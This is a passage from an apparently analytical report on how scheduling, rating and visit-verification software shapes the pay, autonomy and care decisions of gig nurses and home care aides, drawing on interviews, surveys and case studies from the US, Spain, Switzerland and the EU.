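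Van Doorn also takes up Vallas and Schor's description of the platform as a "permissive potentate". The company controls who gets which task, the price of the task and what data is collected, but leaves much of the control over work methods, schedules and performance evaluation to workers and customers. On this model, a platform can give workers real freedom in how they work and remain powerful, because it still makes the decisions that determine their income.

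### One assigned visit

One case in home care is hard for all three views. Suppose an app assigns an aide a half-hour lunchtime visit to a client she has never met. The aide is alone with the client and decides what to do during the visit. Making lunch takes 15 minutes and giving medication takes 5, which leaves 10 for washing the client or sitting with her while she eats.

Defenders of the assistive principle are right that no software tells the aide how to use the ten minutes. But the app assigned her the visit rather than advising her about it. Unless a coordinator checked the match, nobody applied the principle to the decision to send a stranger into the client's home.

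Displacement explains well how the app chooses which aide to send, because its designers decided how much weight to give to travel time and to whether the client already knows the aide. If they also cut the visit to 20 minutes, the aide would still have the right to decide how to give care, but she would have no options left. An aide who is new to the client also has less information to base her decisions on. For example, she may not know that the client always refuses a wash before eating.

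The freedom that care workers still have inside a client's home is a problem for the displacement view. Its supporters can answer that this freedom will last only until companies can monitor the home, and that sensors and compulsory task lists will end it. Evidence on recording software can test this prediction.

The view that judgement moves elsewhere explains both why a platform assigns the work and why it leaves aides some freedom in how they do it. Vallas and Schor's model suggests that a platform will keep control of allocation and price but give up control of work methods, which it can't easily supervise in a private home. Coordinators may also change a bad match by hand. But the control a platform gives up does not always go to the worker. If the client's daughter rates the visit, and the rating affects which shifts the aide sees, the daughter gains some control over how the aide spends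 the visit.

By Van Doorn's argument, two aides with the same app and the same visit may have unequal freedom. An aide with a second income can stay longer with the client, arrive late at the next visit and accept a lower score, while one who needs every shift to pay the rent will probably leave on time.

The example therefore supports the displacement view for the terms of work and the relocation view for care. But the two are connected, because the minutes and the match limit what anyone can do in the kitchen. Counting only the decisions the aide makes there would overstate her discretion.

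### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions, on which the views lead to different expectations:

| Question | AI assists | Judgement moves to the system | Judgement moves to other people or out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which clients a worker sees, when and for what pay? | A person, with the software's help | The software, on terms its designers chose | Coordinators, clients and workers, partly by working round the software |
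| Do workers managed by software have less say over their work? | No, or they have more | Yes | It depends on the job and on how much they need the income |
| Does recording software change what happens in the home? | It frees time for care | Visits come to follow the form | Workers choose what to enter and carry on |
| Do workers overrule recommendations, and do clients benefit? | Yes, when they have good reason, and clients benefit | Seldom, even when the worker is right | Often, though not always openly |
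| Does overruling cost a worker shifts, pay or standing? | No | Yes | Yes, for some, and most for those who depend on the platform |
| Who answers for the software's errors? | Whoever made the final decision | The worker, who could not have prevented them | Several people, some of whom the client never meets |

Some findings would fit all three columns. If an agency's log shows aides accepting 95% of an app's recommendations, the aides may agree with them, may have given up arguing, or may have learned which entries produce the recommendation they want. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to check how often the recommendations were right, find out what happened to aides who refused them, and watch what aides do before they enter anything.

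## Who controls shifts, pay and access to clients

Whoever decides which clients a care worker sees, when and for what pay shapes her work before she meets anyone. Software's role in these decisions is easiest to see in gig nursing apps, because a worker deals with the company almost entirely through her phone and can describe each step.

For *Uber for Nursing*, Wells and Spilda (2024) interviewed 15 registered nurses and 14 nursing assistants who had worked through at least one of four American apps (ShiftMed, ShiftKey, Clipboard Health and CareRev). The interviews took place between November 2023 and September 2024 as part of Fairwork, an international project based in Oxford and Berlin that rates working conditions on platforms. Fairwork's US report (2025) draws on 79 interviews, which also cover delivery, ride-hailing and elder care. Some of the same nursing assistants appear in both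 reports, so the two are closer to one body of evidence than to two. Fairwork's researchers say their interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

### A shift on a gig nursing app

A nursing assistant who joins one of these apps uploads her certificate, her vaccination records and negative tests for tuberculosis and drugs. Software screens the application, and nobody interviews her. Researchers in Ontario heard about similar steps when they interviewed 20 women who looked for care work through platforms. One said signing up took two to three hours, on top of the weeks a police check can take. Another found that she could no longer accept shifts, and eventually learned that her app treated a police check as out of date after six months.

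The worker then looks for a shift. On ShiftKey, she bids against other workers by entering an hourly rate. Ashley, a nursing assistant in rural Pennsylvania, told Wells and Spilda that she repeatedly lowers her rate to win. The AI Now Institute's 2026 follow-up, also titled *Uber for Nursing*, adds that the app recommends a bid, which may be $23.25 one time and $25.58 another. If a worker's bid is too high, the app labels it "Fair". If she bids too many times, she has to accept the facility's default rate.

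The Markup reported that the rates facilities offer through Clipboard rise with demand, which helped to attract nurses in 2021, when many were leaving the profession. Wells and Spilda found that a single app can pay two nurses different amounts for the same hours in the same hospital. They suggest that the apps may use what they know about a nurse, such as the rates she has accepted before or the debts she holds, to estimate the lowest pay she will accept. The legal scholar Veena Dubal calls this "algorithmic wage discrimination". The interviews don't establish that it happens on these apps, because nurses who bid different amounts would be paid differently anyway. To detect personal pricing, a researcher would have to compare what an app offers two equally qualified workers for the same shift before either bids.

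Software usually approves the worker for the shift and notifies her and the facility, although some hospitals choose from the available workers by hand. The hospital can still cancel an approved shift. Dana, a nurse in St Louis who uses CareRev, arranges childcare for her son and then wakes at five in the morning to find out whether the hospital has cancelled. CareRev pays her nothing if the hospital cancels more than two hours before the start, but she sometimes receives two to four hours' pay if it cancels later. If Dana cancels at the last minute, her attendance rating falls.

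The worker has to share her location on the way to the facility, and she clocks in and out on her phone. Some workers lost pay because a weak signal kept them from logging in. The hospital can also shorten a shift after it has begun, and the app doesn't pay for the lost hours.

The facility rates the worker's attendance, punctuality and performance, and the company adds its own score. ShiftMed's score depends partly on how many shifts she completes and how early she cancels, and staying late can lower it. In a nursing home, staying late may mean finishing a handover or sitting with a frightened resident.

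A low score can delay a worker's access to new shifts or get her suspended, and workers suspect it also lowers the pay they are offered. Kristin, a nursing assistant in Oregon, collapsed in pain while moving a patient and had trouble getting anyone's permission to leave. Clipboard paid her nothing for that shift, saying she had walked out, and deactivated her account for two weeks. ShiftKey's contract lets the company end a worker's access for any reason. Fairwork rated 11 platforms and gave none of them a point for having a fair process for such decisions, because it could not find enough evidence of one. It adds that a platform without the point may still have such a process.

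Nursing assistants in Wells and Spilda's study reported earning an average of $22 an hour, against a national average of $18.33 for employed assistants, and nurses reported $59 against $45.42. The gap shrinks once workers pay their costs. Ashley averages $23 an hour on ShiftKey and takes home roughly $13. The company's fees explain little of the difference. In 2024 they were $6 a shift plus $2 for immediate payment, or $1 an hour over eight hours. Much of the rest is probably payroll tax and the cost of travel, uniforms and equipment, which she pays herself because ShiftKey treats her as an independent contractor. According to Fortune (2026), Clipboard and ShiftKey have backed state bills that would confirm that status or exempt them from employment rules.

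### Matching an aide with a client

Home care agencies can use software for the same decisions. According to the vendor's page, Teambridge's *Home Care Scheduling Software* takes into account client fit, the aide's availability, training and credentials, and the requirements of the visit. Coordinators, schedulers and branch managers use it to publish the schedule and find a replacement when an aide drops out.

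A program like this would normally remove the aides who can't do the visit and then rank the others. Suppose two qualified aides are free for a lunchtime visit. One has visited the client 20 times and knows how she likes to eat, but lives 40 minutes away. The other has never met her and lives 10 minutes away. The software deducts one point for each minute of travel and adds a bonus if the aide knows the client. The familiar aide ranks first, and gets the visit, only if the agency sets the bonus above 30 points.

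A coordinator can override the ranking, but she needs time to review it and a reason to doubt it. The best reason is often something that only the familiar aide knows, and that aide may never learn that the software considered her for the visit.

Papa, an American company that sends companions to older people, gives its workers more choice by letting them pick visits in the app, but it then manages those visits closely. According to Fairwork, the company's software tracks workers' location, alerts them if they are too far away to reach the next client on time, and prompts them to survey clients about their wellbeing. Clients can rate the worker, but many don't. The company generates its own rating from punctuality, cancellations and other measures.

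Papa's workers have limited say over which clients they see again. A worker in Michigan who reported sexual harassment learned all she could do was block the client in the app. Blocking protects her, but she loses the income, and the company may send someone else to the same house. Another worker arrived to find her client dead. She said the call centre asked her to wait for the paramedics, and Papa paid her for only one hour.

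Papa has also gone back to having staff verify the behavioural checks on its workers, a step it had automated. The change is part of a safety programme that Papa announced in 2024, a year after Bloomberg reported more than a dozen allegations of sexual harassment, assault and theft involving its workers and clients.

### How the business model divides control

A comparison of platforms in Spain shows how much depends on the company's business model. For *Regimes of socio-technical control in Spanish care platform work*, Rodríguez-Modroño and Medina-Calvo (2026) mapped 34 platforms and interviewed 22 workers, 16 of them born in Latin America. They compared marketplaces and on-demand platforms with digital agencies, which recruit a carer for a family online and handle her contract.

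Marketplaces gave workers the most formal freedom, letting them choose their clients, set their prices and manage their own hours. But some had to pay a subscription before they could contact a family, and one said that a new post drew at least 20 messages or calls within an hour. Workers competed by lowering their prices and improving their profiles without pay. Families' reviews affected how high a profile appeared in searches. One worker who was sexually harassed received bad reviews in retaliation, and platforms offered little help beyond reviewing such comments by email.

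On-demand platforms, which in Spain mostly supply cleaners, assigned short jobs and recommended or fixed the rates. One platform ranked workers from bronze to diamond, and a worker said the company took five or six euros from each job while she was at bronze. Another worker stopped receiving offers after she raised her price.

The digital agencies offered contracts and social security, and some workers valued the legal protection. But workers had almost no say over tasks, hours or wages, because agency staff negotiated with the families. One live-in carer found that the family she worked for expected more days than her contract specified. Another carer lost her place after a mix-up between two supervisors. People held much of the control in these agencies and often managed carers through WhatsApp messages, so the view that judgement moves to the software fits these agencies less well than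 it fits ShiftKey.

The Ontario interviews cast some doubt on the idea that marketplaces give workers more freedom. One woman noticed that the same family's post showed a higher rate when she raised the minimum pay in her search. The platform may have done this only to show each job in as many searches as possible, but a worker who searched at the lower rate would not have known that she could ask for more. On-demand apps usually made the rate for each shift clear, but shifts went to whoever applied first, and a worker who stopped to read which ward a shift was on sometimes lost it. Hospitals and care homes then approved the applicant by hand.

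In Switzerland, by contrast, nurses on one commercial platform listed the shifts they were willing to work, and hospitals, care homes and home care services booked them. Nurses could hide their availability from any institution they wanted to avoid. *Work Schedule Preferences and Shift Schedules of Per‐Diem Nurses* (Dettling and Liberatore, 2026) analysed a rare set of booking records from the platform, covering a year and 309 nurses whom a temporary staffing agency employed at a fixed hourly rate. In 2022 the nurses offered 9,783 shifts, and institutions booked 8,604 (88%). Half of the nurses had an average of 24 days' notice or more, and only about 15% of bookings came within a week of the shift.

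These figures probably overstate the platform's success a little. The records include bookings but not later cancellations, and Swiss hospitals were short of nurses that year. Nurses may also have learned to offer the shifts that institutions wanted. Even so, the Swiss agency filled thousands of shifts without asking nurses to underbid each other.

| Platform | Who makes the match | Who sets the pay | What the worker can refuse |
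|---|---|---|---|
| ShiftKey, US | Software, or sometimes the facility | Workers' competing bids, or the facility's default rate | Any shift, but cancelling one lowers her rating |
| Marketplaces, Spain | The family, from ranked profiles | The worker, under pressure from competitors | Any job |
| On-demand platforms, Spain | The platform | Mostly the platform | Jobs, at the risk of fewer offers |
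| Digital agencies, Spain | Agency staff, partly with software | The agency and the family | Little once she has the job |
| Staffing agency, Switzerland | The institution, from shifts the nurse offers | The agency, at a fixed rate | Any institution, but a booking is binding |

Pay and security vary partly with employment status. Fairwork gave 11 American platforms scores out of ten. ShiftMed, which employs its nurses, received two points, one for paying at least the minimum wage and one for clear contract terms. Papa received one point, for its contract terms. The other nine, including ShiftKey, Clipboard and CareRev, received none.

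### From the terms of work to the care

Rules about shifts can override a worker's judgement about her patients. When Kristin tested positive for COVID-19, she judged, correctly, that she should stay away from patients, but she couldn't find a way to cancel her shift on Clipboard without losing attendance points. The facility refused her request to cancel it, so she went to work. Sadie, a care home nurse in Ohio, told Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, that Clipboard had frozen her account for infractions that included cancelling a shift because she was ill.

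Two accounts can't show that gig nurses work while ill more often than employed nurses, and Wells and Spilda had no comparison group. Employed staff without sick pay also lose wages if they stay home with a fever, but gig nurses get a lower score on the app as well.

Many gig workers also arrive without knowing the ward. Most facilities gave Wells and Spilda's interviewees no orientation, and some workers couldn't find the supply cupboard or open patients' records. A nurse who can't see which medicines a resident takes or whether they need help eating is formally free to use her judgement but has little to base it on. ShiftKey advises workers to arrive early and find their way around, which they do unpaid.

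The AI Now Institute cites a federal inspection of a Nebraska nursing home after a resident's death. Inspectors found that staff working through ShiftKey had not properly carried out a checklist for resuscitation, and that ShiftKey gave no orientation or training on the home's policies. The case shows that a home can put a worker in charge of an emergency procedure when neither the home nor the app has made sure she knows it, though it doesn't prove that training would have saved the resident.

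Employing the nurses doesn't solve the problem. Shakayla, a nurse in Los Angeles, had trouble finding supplies and opening records on shifts for ShiftMed, the highest-rated platform in Fairwork's report. Crystal, a nursing assistant in New York who also works for ShiftMed, often looks after 30 nursing home residents and brings her own thermometer and blood pressure cuff. She said she has to be careful not to let her standards slip when no manager is in the building.

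Single-shift work breaks up nurses' relationships with patients even when the nurses have plenty of choice. Half of the Swiss nurses who worked at least one shift during the year worked in three institutions or fewer, and the typical nurse worked only about four shifts in each. It is less clear whether this harms patients. Dettling and Liberatore cite studies that link temporary nurses to worse safety and others that found no effect on the quality of care.

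In some cases the platform itself keeps a worker from returning to the same clients. Crystal found a nursing home she thought was better run than the rest and wanted a permanent job there, but the home told her that its contract with ShiftMed did not allow it. The residents lost a nursing assistant who wanted to stay, and Crystal kept caring for people she did not know. In her case, ShiftMed's control over access to clients did more to break continuity of care than her preference for flexible hours.

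Permanent staff can lose as well. For the doctoral thesis *Uberized Care* (2024), the anthropologist Lien did 15 months of fieldwork between 2019 and 2021 in two American nursing homes that relied heavily on gig nurses. Bayuo, Baffour and colleagues summarise the findings in *Gigification of Nursing Services* (2026), a review of 16 sources from the United States, Britain and Canada. Gig nurses gained income and autonomy, managers lost some of their oversight, and an uneven division of duties demoralised permanent staff. Wells and Spilda explain that gig nurses were expensive, so the home admitted more residents to pay for them, which left its own employees with heavier caseloads, more weekend work and unpaid extra duties.

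The gig workers whom Wells and Spilda interviewed often described the opposite. Several said that regular staff ignored them or left them the hardest patients, and Dana went home in tears after one such shift. Both accounts can be true, because a gig nurse can avoid an unpopular weekend, which then falls to an employee, but has little say over which patients she gets once she is on the ward. Wells and Spilda heard mainly from gig workers, whereas Lien watched both groups at work, so Lien's fieldwork is the better guide to how the burden fell in those two homes, though neither study shows how it falls in others.

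### Which workers gain

Nineteen of Wells and Spilda's 29 interviewees planned to keep using the apps because, overall, they liked the work, and two said they would otherwise leave health care. Many needed hours that fitted around children, a spouse or an ageing parent. Kristin, despite her trouble with Clipboard, valued being able to keep weekends free. The interviews may somewhat overstate support for the apps, because Fairwork interviewed only people who had used a platform for at least three months, which excluded anyone who gave up or lost their account sooner.

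Some gig workers also gain discretion over care. Lien (2026), in *Contesting Nursing*, interviewed care workers and managers in American nursing homes and found that gig workers call themselves "helpers" rather than staff. This label lets them turn down demands on their time and emotions without seeming uncaring. It works because they can easily leave a home that treats them badly. Some felt insecure, but none wanted to return to regular employment. Korn (2025), in *Informal Home Care in the Digital Transformation*, cites earlier research showing that a strong caring ethic can lead elder care workers to exploit themselves, and the helper role is one defence against that. It may also mean that residents are cared for by someone who has decided in advance to limit the time and emotion she gives them.

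Workers with another income can ignore a bad offer. Of the 29 workers, 14 said that they couldn't live on the apps alone. Crystal works full-time in a hair salon, and Aisha, a ShiftKey worker in Georgia, has a full-time job in a long-term care facility. The typical Swiss nurse worked 12 shifts in the year, so the platform was a sideline for most of them. Van Doorn's study of couriers and cleaners also linked freedom on an app to having money from elsewhere.

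Hospitals can offer similar flexibility without an outside marketplace. Helmer, writing in the nursing trade press, describes an app that Mercy, a hospital group based in St Louis, launched in 2022. More than 50 nurses joined the pilot, including school nurses who wanted extra income and parents who wanted a few hours of bedside work a month. In Britain, hospitals run their own pools of temporary staff, known as banks. One case study in Bayuo and colleagues' review found that bank work was easier to combine with childcare than the part-time hospital jobs on offer. Bank nurses had less access to training and were never fully part of the team, but they could return to the same employer's wards.

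Staff shortages may account for as much of workers' gains from these platforms as the software does. One woman in Ontario took app shifts during the pandemic because they paid far more than her regular job, and she could stop when the rates became equal because she still had that job. Workers in Spain without a residence permit often can't get a regular job. A marketplace or an on-demand platform may be their easiest way into paid work, and several interviewees valued it for that reason. These workers are also the least able to refuse a low rate or a difficult family, and they have the most to lose from a bad review.

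## What surveys show about software management and autonomy

Surveys of thousands of people can suggest how common the gig nurses' experiences are, although most respondents work for ordinary employers and few provide care.

### How many workers software manages

The widest comparison between countries is *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), which surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The survey covered 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, including setting schedules, assigning clients, tracking location and penalising poor performance. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of managers in the United States said their firm had at least one of these tools, compared with an average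 of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that 76% of American managers said their firm had ten or more, while European firms typically had three to five.

Workers report much less software management. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) presents a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries, commissioned by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Of the workers surveyed, 24% said software allocated their shifts, 21% said it allocated their tasks, and 7% said it could cancel their shifts if their rating fell too low.

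| Country | Managers whose firm uses at least one of 15 tools | Workers whose shifts software allocates |
|---|---|---|
| France | 81% | 27% |
| Germany | 78% | 23% |
| Italy | 76% | 20% |
| Spain | 78% | 32% |

Both sets of figures can be right. A firm counts in the first column even if it uses only one tool on a few of its staff, and the OECD includes software that only collects data about workers. A home care agency that only logged when aides arrived would therefore count. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues asked about systems that do a supervisor's job with little or no human input, and they criticise the OECD's definition for grouping simple time records with intrusive surveillance. Their question is the better guide to an aide's discretion, because recording when she arrives doesn't determine which client she sees.

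Their results also suggest that software manages workers more when they use a phone or tablet instead of a computer. People who used a phone or tablet at work but no computer, as many home care aides do, reported an average of 1.62 of the eight practices in the survey, compared with 0.90 for those who used only a computer. In the health sector, software often gave workers shifts, tasks or instructions but seldom rated or rewarded them, so the attendance scores on gig nursing apps are probably unusual in European health care. Software allocated shifts to 46% of physiotherapy technicians and assistants, but the survey reached only 44 of them.

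### Managers' doubts

Sixty per cent of the managers in the OECD survey said the tools improved their decisions by giving them more information and autonomy and letting them decide faster. A manager's added autonomy may reduce a worker's. When a coordinator can reassign a client in seconds, for example, the aide who had visited that client for a year may lose some freedom.

Nearly two thirds of the managers who used the tools also reported at least one problem with them. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%). Almost as many said they couldn't follow the software's logic (27%) or that it didn't adequately protect workers' physical and mental health (27%). Managers have little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own firm's software, so their reports of problems are more credible than their praise.

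The first doubt is a problem for the assistive principle, and company policies have not removed it. Almost 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or consultation with workers, so most of the managers who reported problems must work at firms that have one.

### A weak link with autonomy

The EU survey offers only slight support for the idea that software management generally takes autonomy away from workers. Those who reported more of it reported slightly less autonomy. The correlation was −0.05, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 would mean that autonomy always fell as software management rose. That accounts for about 0.25% of the differences in autonomy between workers.

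Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues treat this as a first look, because they had not yet allowed for differences between countries, sectors and occupations. Two smaller groups had more stress and less autonomy and flexibility than other workers. About 2% of workers were subject to every form of digital monitoring and software management in the survey, and another 7% had software that tracked their movements and directed their work. The second group works mostly in mining, transport and logistics, but an aide whose phone reports her location and directs her to her next visit is in a similar position.

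A weak average effect can also hide strong effects that cancel out. Suppose an agency gives 100 aides a scheduling app. Fifty have a second income and use the app to turn down shifts they don't want, so their autonomy rises by one point. The other fifty need every shift and feel they must accept whatever the app offers, so theirs falls by one point. The average doesn't change, although the app has affected everyone. We would expect this pattern if judgement moves to other people, but we would also see a weak average effect if the software made little difference.

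Smaller surveys have reported clearer harm. FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democratic parties, published a survey of Norwegian workers by Nagell that linked algorithmic management to less autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress, although much depended on workplace conditions. UNI Europa, a federation of trade unions, and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, surveyed about 1,400 workers across Europe for *Algorithmic management*. People who respond to a union's survey may be unhappier with their employer than those who ignore it.

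### Which autonomy, and whether workers can object

Lu (2026) reviewed 41 sources in *The algorithmic management paradox* and argues that results conflict partly because researchers use "autonomy" to mean different things. Scheduling autonomy is a say over when to work, method autonomy over how to do a task, and decision-making autonomy over goals, priorities and exceptions. For an aide, scheduling autonomy is part of her discretion over the terms of work, and the other two are close to her discretion over care. A nurse who moves from a hospital rota to an app may gain scheduling autonomy and lose some of the other two. If a survey asks only how much autonomy she has, she may give the same answer before and after the move.

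Software that controls how workers do a task can make routine work, such as collecting goods in a warehouse, faster and more consistent. Lu expects the same control to harm work that is ambiguous or depends on relationships, as much of home care does, but says few field studies have compared the two directly. The evidence on electronic monitoring is firmer. Lu cites meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, that link it to more stress and lower job satisfaction, with little sign of better performance.

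Workers seem to react less badly when they can understand a decision and object to it. In one study that Lu cites, truck drivers who found their company's software more transparent also felt more fairly treated and were less inclined to quit. But transparency can have the opposite effect if workers learn the rules and consider them unfair. Lu therefore argues that, besides an explanation, workers need a way to appeal, a way to correct errors, and a person who reviews the decision. For a nurse who lost points because she was ill, that would mean someone with the power to restore them. Lu coded all the sources alone and presents these conclusions as propositions for others to test.

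Noponen and colleagues concluded from their review that income dependence may be the most important influence on how much autonomy platform workers feel they have. This agrees with the gig nurses' accounts. Their finding that companies mostly use software for control is less certain, because they searched for "algorithmic management" and three close variants, and they acknowledge that researchers rarely use such terms for software that helps workers organise themselves. They note that the literature they reviewed largely overlooks Buurtzorg, a Dutch nursing company that uses technology to support self-directed teams of 12 nurses.

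Workers may also get better software if they help to design it. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which workers, managers and works council representatives, whom staff elect, discussed a new technology. They agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve workers' jobs. Nobody used the design in a real workplace, so the experiment is evidence that workers and managers can agree on a design, but not that the design would work.

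### How one survey measured it

Wang and Kunasekaran (2026), in *When algorithms set the roster*, surveyed 635 frontline employees of 12 hotels in Shandong, China. Hotels, like nursing homes, need staff at night, at weekends and on holidays. Four questions measured how far employees thought an automated system decided when and how long they worked. Three more asked how often their weekly hours were unpredictable, their shifts changed at short notice, or they failed to get time off they had requested. High scores on these three meant low control over working time.

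Employees who reported more automated scheduling reported less control. With an averagely supportive supervisor, an employee with one standard deviation more exposure would be expected to score about a third of a standard deviation higher on low control (coefficient 0.338). The coefficient fell to 0.248 when Wang and Kunasekaran adjusted for weekly hours and night work.

They then linked low control to conflict between work and family, and that conflict to burnout. The product of the three coefficients in this chain is 0.338 × 0.318 × 0.493, or about 0.053. Exposure one standard deviation higher was therefore associated, through this chain, with burnout about 0.05 standard deviations higher. Adjusting for working time and family circumstances reduced the figure to 0.023.

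The link between automated scheduling and low control was about twice as strong among employees whose supervisors gave little support with family needs (0.453) as among those whose supervisors gave a lot (0.222). An agency aide may have a coordinator who can give this support, while a nurse on a gig app often has nobody to ask. But Wang and Kunasekaran didn't check whether any supervisor had changed a shift, and supportive supervisors may simply work in hotels that give more notice of shifts.

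The survey recorded what employees believed about the software, but the researchers never examined the software itself. An employee may blame an algorithm for a change that her manager made by hand and then published in an app. Every participant had recently had a schedule at least partly produced or influenced by an automated or electronic system, so there was no comparison group on handwritten rosters. All the answers came from one questionnaire, and an exhausted employee may answer every question more gloomily. The researchers also didn't record which hotel each person worked for, so they couldn't separate the software's effect from that of working in a badly run hotel.

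### Hospital staff

The closest evidence on care comes from hospitals, and it is much more favourable to software. *Algorithmic Management in the Healthcare Sector* (Bisaschi, Calderoni and colleagues, 2025) compares case studies of four Italian and two French hospitals for the Joint Research Centre. The Italian tools included a video link that lets a neurologist assess a stroke patient remotely. The French hospitals used software to predict how many emergency patients would need a bed.

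Staff at all six hospitals generally said that people still made the medical decisions. Some nurses gained autonomy. With the video link, a nurse could take charge of a stroke patient and start the consultation with the neurologist, although an emergency doctor still had to be present. But earlier research on three of the Italian hospitals suggested that nurses' workloads grew as they took on new tasks.

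One French doctor gave a less reassuring account of the prediction software, saying that if it gives a patient a 98% chance of admission, staff no longer have to discuss whether to admit her. They still have the formal authority to send her home, but the prediction has replaced the discussion in which they might have decided to do so. If the figure is accurate, this saves time in 98 cases out of 100 and admits two patients who might otherwise have gone home. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, but it still transfers real authority to the software, and the doctors did not describe it that way.

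Neither French hospital used its software to assess staff. The head of one emergency unit thought the hospital might eventually compare doctors' decisions with the software's, while the head of the other said he would oppose using the software to measure performance.

Bisaschi and colleagues conclude that the tools improved the quality of working life. Their French evidence comes from 15 interviews, including some with managers and people who had built the software. None of the six hospitals consulted unions, and the researchers did not interview employee representatives in France. Doctors have much more power to ignore a tool than most aides do, so the good results may owe as much to the staff's status as to the software.

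Nurses disagree more sharply with software that scores patients' acuity, meaning how much nursing care each one needs, and recommends staffing levels from the scores. Suppose it recommends four nurses for a ward, but the nurse in charge thinks she needs five because two patients are frightened and take half an hour to feed. A survey can measure how often nurses disagree with such scores, but not who is right. Unions have run some of these surveys, and those campaigning for more staff have an interest in high figures, while software companies have an interest in low ones. A better test would compare the software's and the nurse's assessments with what happened on the ward afterwards, such as missed medication or falls.

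### What the companies' records could add

Hardly any of this research reports separate results for home care workers. The EU survey has a single health category in its comparison of sectors, so it reveals little about aides who work alone in clients' homes. Gig nurses are also hard to identify in general surveys, because many use the apps as a sideline and may describe only their main job.

Researchers could use companies' own records to answer some of the questions that surveys can't. Suppose a home care agency introduced scheduling software in ten branches in January and in ten similar branches in July. From January to June, a researcher could compare the two groups on how much notice aides received, how often their clients changed and how many of their requests for time off the agency refused. The researcher could also survey aides in both groups to find out whether they felt the difference.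 If the agency chose at random which branches went first, the comparison could separate the effect of the software from the effect of a badly run branch.

Records from gig nursing apps could support an even more detailed study, because they show which shifts each nurse could see, at what pay rate, and how her score changed after a cancellation. Outside researchers rarely get access to company records, and the Swiss booking data were an exception.

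## How recording and monitoring software affects care in the home

People who think that software displaces workers' judgement expect it to control work inside the client's home too, once companies can monitor what happens there. American home care is an early test of this prediction because a 2016 federal law requires states to log the personal care and home health visits that Medicaid pays for.

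### How electronic visit verification works

The 21st Century Cures Act requires a state's electronic visit verification (EVV) system to record six facts about each visit: the type of service, who receives it, who provides it, the date, the place, and when it starts and ends. A state that doesn't comply loses some of its federal Medicaid funding. Congress left the choice of technology to the states, so systems differ. *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers* (Miller, Breslin and Chapman, 2021) describes these systems through interviews with 12 clients and eight workers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas.

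When an aide arrives, she logs in by calling a number from the client's landline or by using an app on her own phone or one issued by the state. She enters her ID number and, in some systems, the client's. Before leaving, she logs out the same way and enters a code for the type of service. All the interviewees said that a single code covered personal care, so the record doesn't show whether a visit was spent washing a client or helping her eat. Some clients also have to confirm the visit with a signature or by voice, and the voice software sometimes fails to pick up a client with a speech impairment.

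The law requires a location but not satellite tracking (GPS), which Ohio chose to use on the phones it issued. One worker with a state phone had to log in and out within 100 feet of a set point, a boundary known as a geofence. The client's care plan specifies whether the aide may work anywhere else, and someone usually has to register those places in the system in advance.

If the aide logs in late, from the wrong place or not at all, somebody has to correct the record. An aide hired directly by the client usually corrects it herself, by manual entry. An agency aide asks the office to correct it and then has to keep checking that the office has done so. Her pay depends on the correction because payroll relies on the EVV record. One client said that a location error could delay an aide's pay by one to three weeks. Shestack, a student at Harvard Law School, cites an Arkansas aide whose pay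 was $900 short because of faults in the state's system.

### One outing

One aide interviewed by Miller and colleagues used to get calls from a client asking to change the time and place of a visit. If a three-hour visit was booked for ten o'clock, for example, the client might call from church, where an event was running late, and ask the aide to meet her there at eleven. The aide would agree and put the usual hours on her paper timesheet.

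Suppose a client wants her aide to meet her at church for a three-hour visit, but the church is outside the geofence for electronic visit verification (EVV) and nobody has registered it. The aide can log in at the client's empty house and then drive to the church, which uses up part of the three hours. She can log in at the church and ask for a correction, but her pay for the visit, about $39 at the 2020 median wage for this work, is then held until someone answers. Or she can tell the client to be home by ten. No rule forbids the client to stay at church, but a low-paid aide has a good reason to prefer the last option. A client who knows this will probably stop asking, so the login rule ends up limiting where she spends her morning.

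Shestack cites a 2020 survey in which people who received home care said they left home less often because they feared geofencing restrictions. In *Electronic Visit Verification*, a 2021 report based partly on interviews with 20 workers and clients, Mateescu found that monitoring had a chilling effect on the daily lives of disabled and older people. In one case, Rafaela has two young children and is the registered carer of her mother, Ana. On busy days she brings Ana to her own house, and the app flags those visits. Some states treat every location outside the client's home as non-compliant, while others let aides or clients enter planned destinations in advance. Entering destinations in advance helps with regular trips, such as weekly shopping, but not with unplanned ones, such as a trip prompted by a phone call from church.

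EVV also affects the first and last minutes of a visit. Clients told Miller and colleagues that they sometimes needed the toilet as soon as the aide arrived and had to wait while she logged in. One aide described cleaning out a client's refrigerator at the end of a shift. With a paper timesheet, she would have finished at 4:15 and written 4:00. With EVV, she logged out on time and then went back to finish. She gave the client 15 unpaid minutes either way, but EVV records exactly when her paid work stops. Mateescu (2024) argues in *Working against the Clock* that EVV has become a tool for separating paid from unpaid care more finely.

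Some of these limits are older than the software. Medicaid care plans already restricted hours and, in some programmes, where care could take place. Paper timesheets let aides and clients bend those restrictions a little, and EVV removed most of that flexibility. So the evidence supports the displacement view only in part. The systems in these three states strongly influence when a visit starts, when it ends and where it can happen, but because they use one code for all personal care, they do not specify what the aide should do during it.

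A system that tracks an aide also tracks her client. One client interviewed by Miller and colleagues had survived a sexual assault, and her attacker was still stalking her. She used a post office box to hide where she lived, but electronic visit verification required her real address. Another client lost an aide who lived in a women's shelter and didn't feel safe with the app on her phone. Households may also monitor care workers. *Oh, you're watching me* (2025), a study of care workers' experiences of surveillance, describes care platforms as adding to the scrutiny domestic workers already get from their employers.

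### The case for checking

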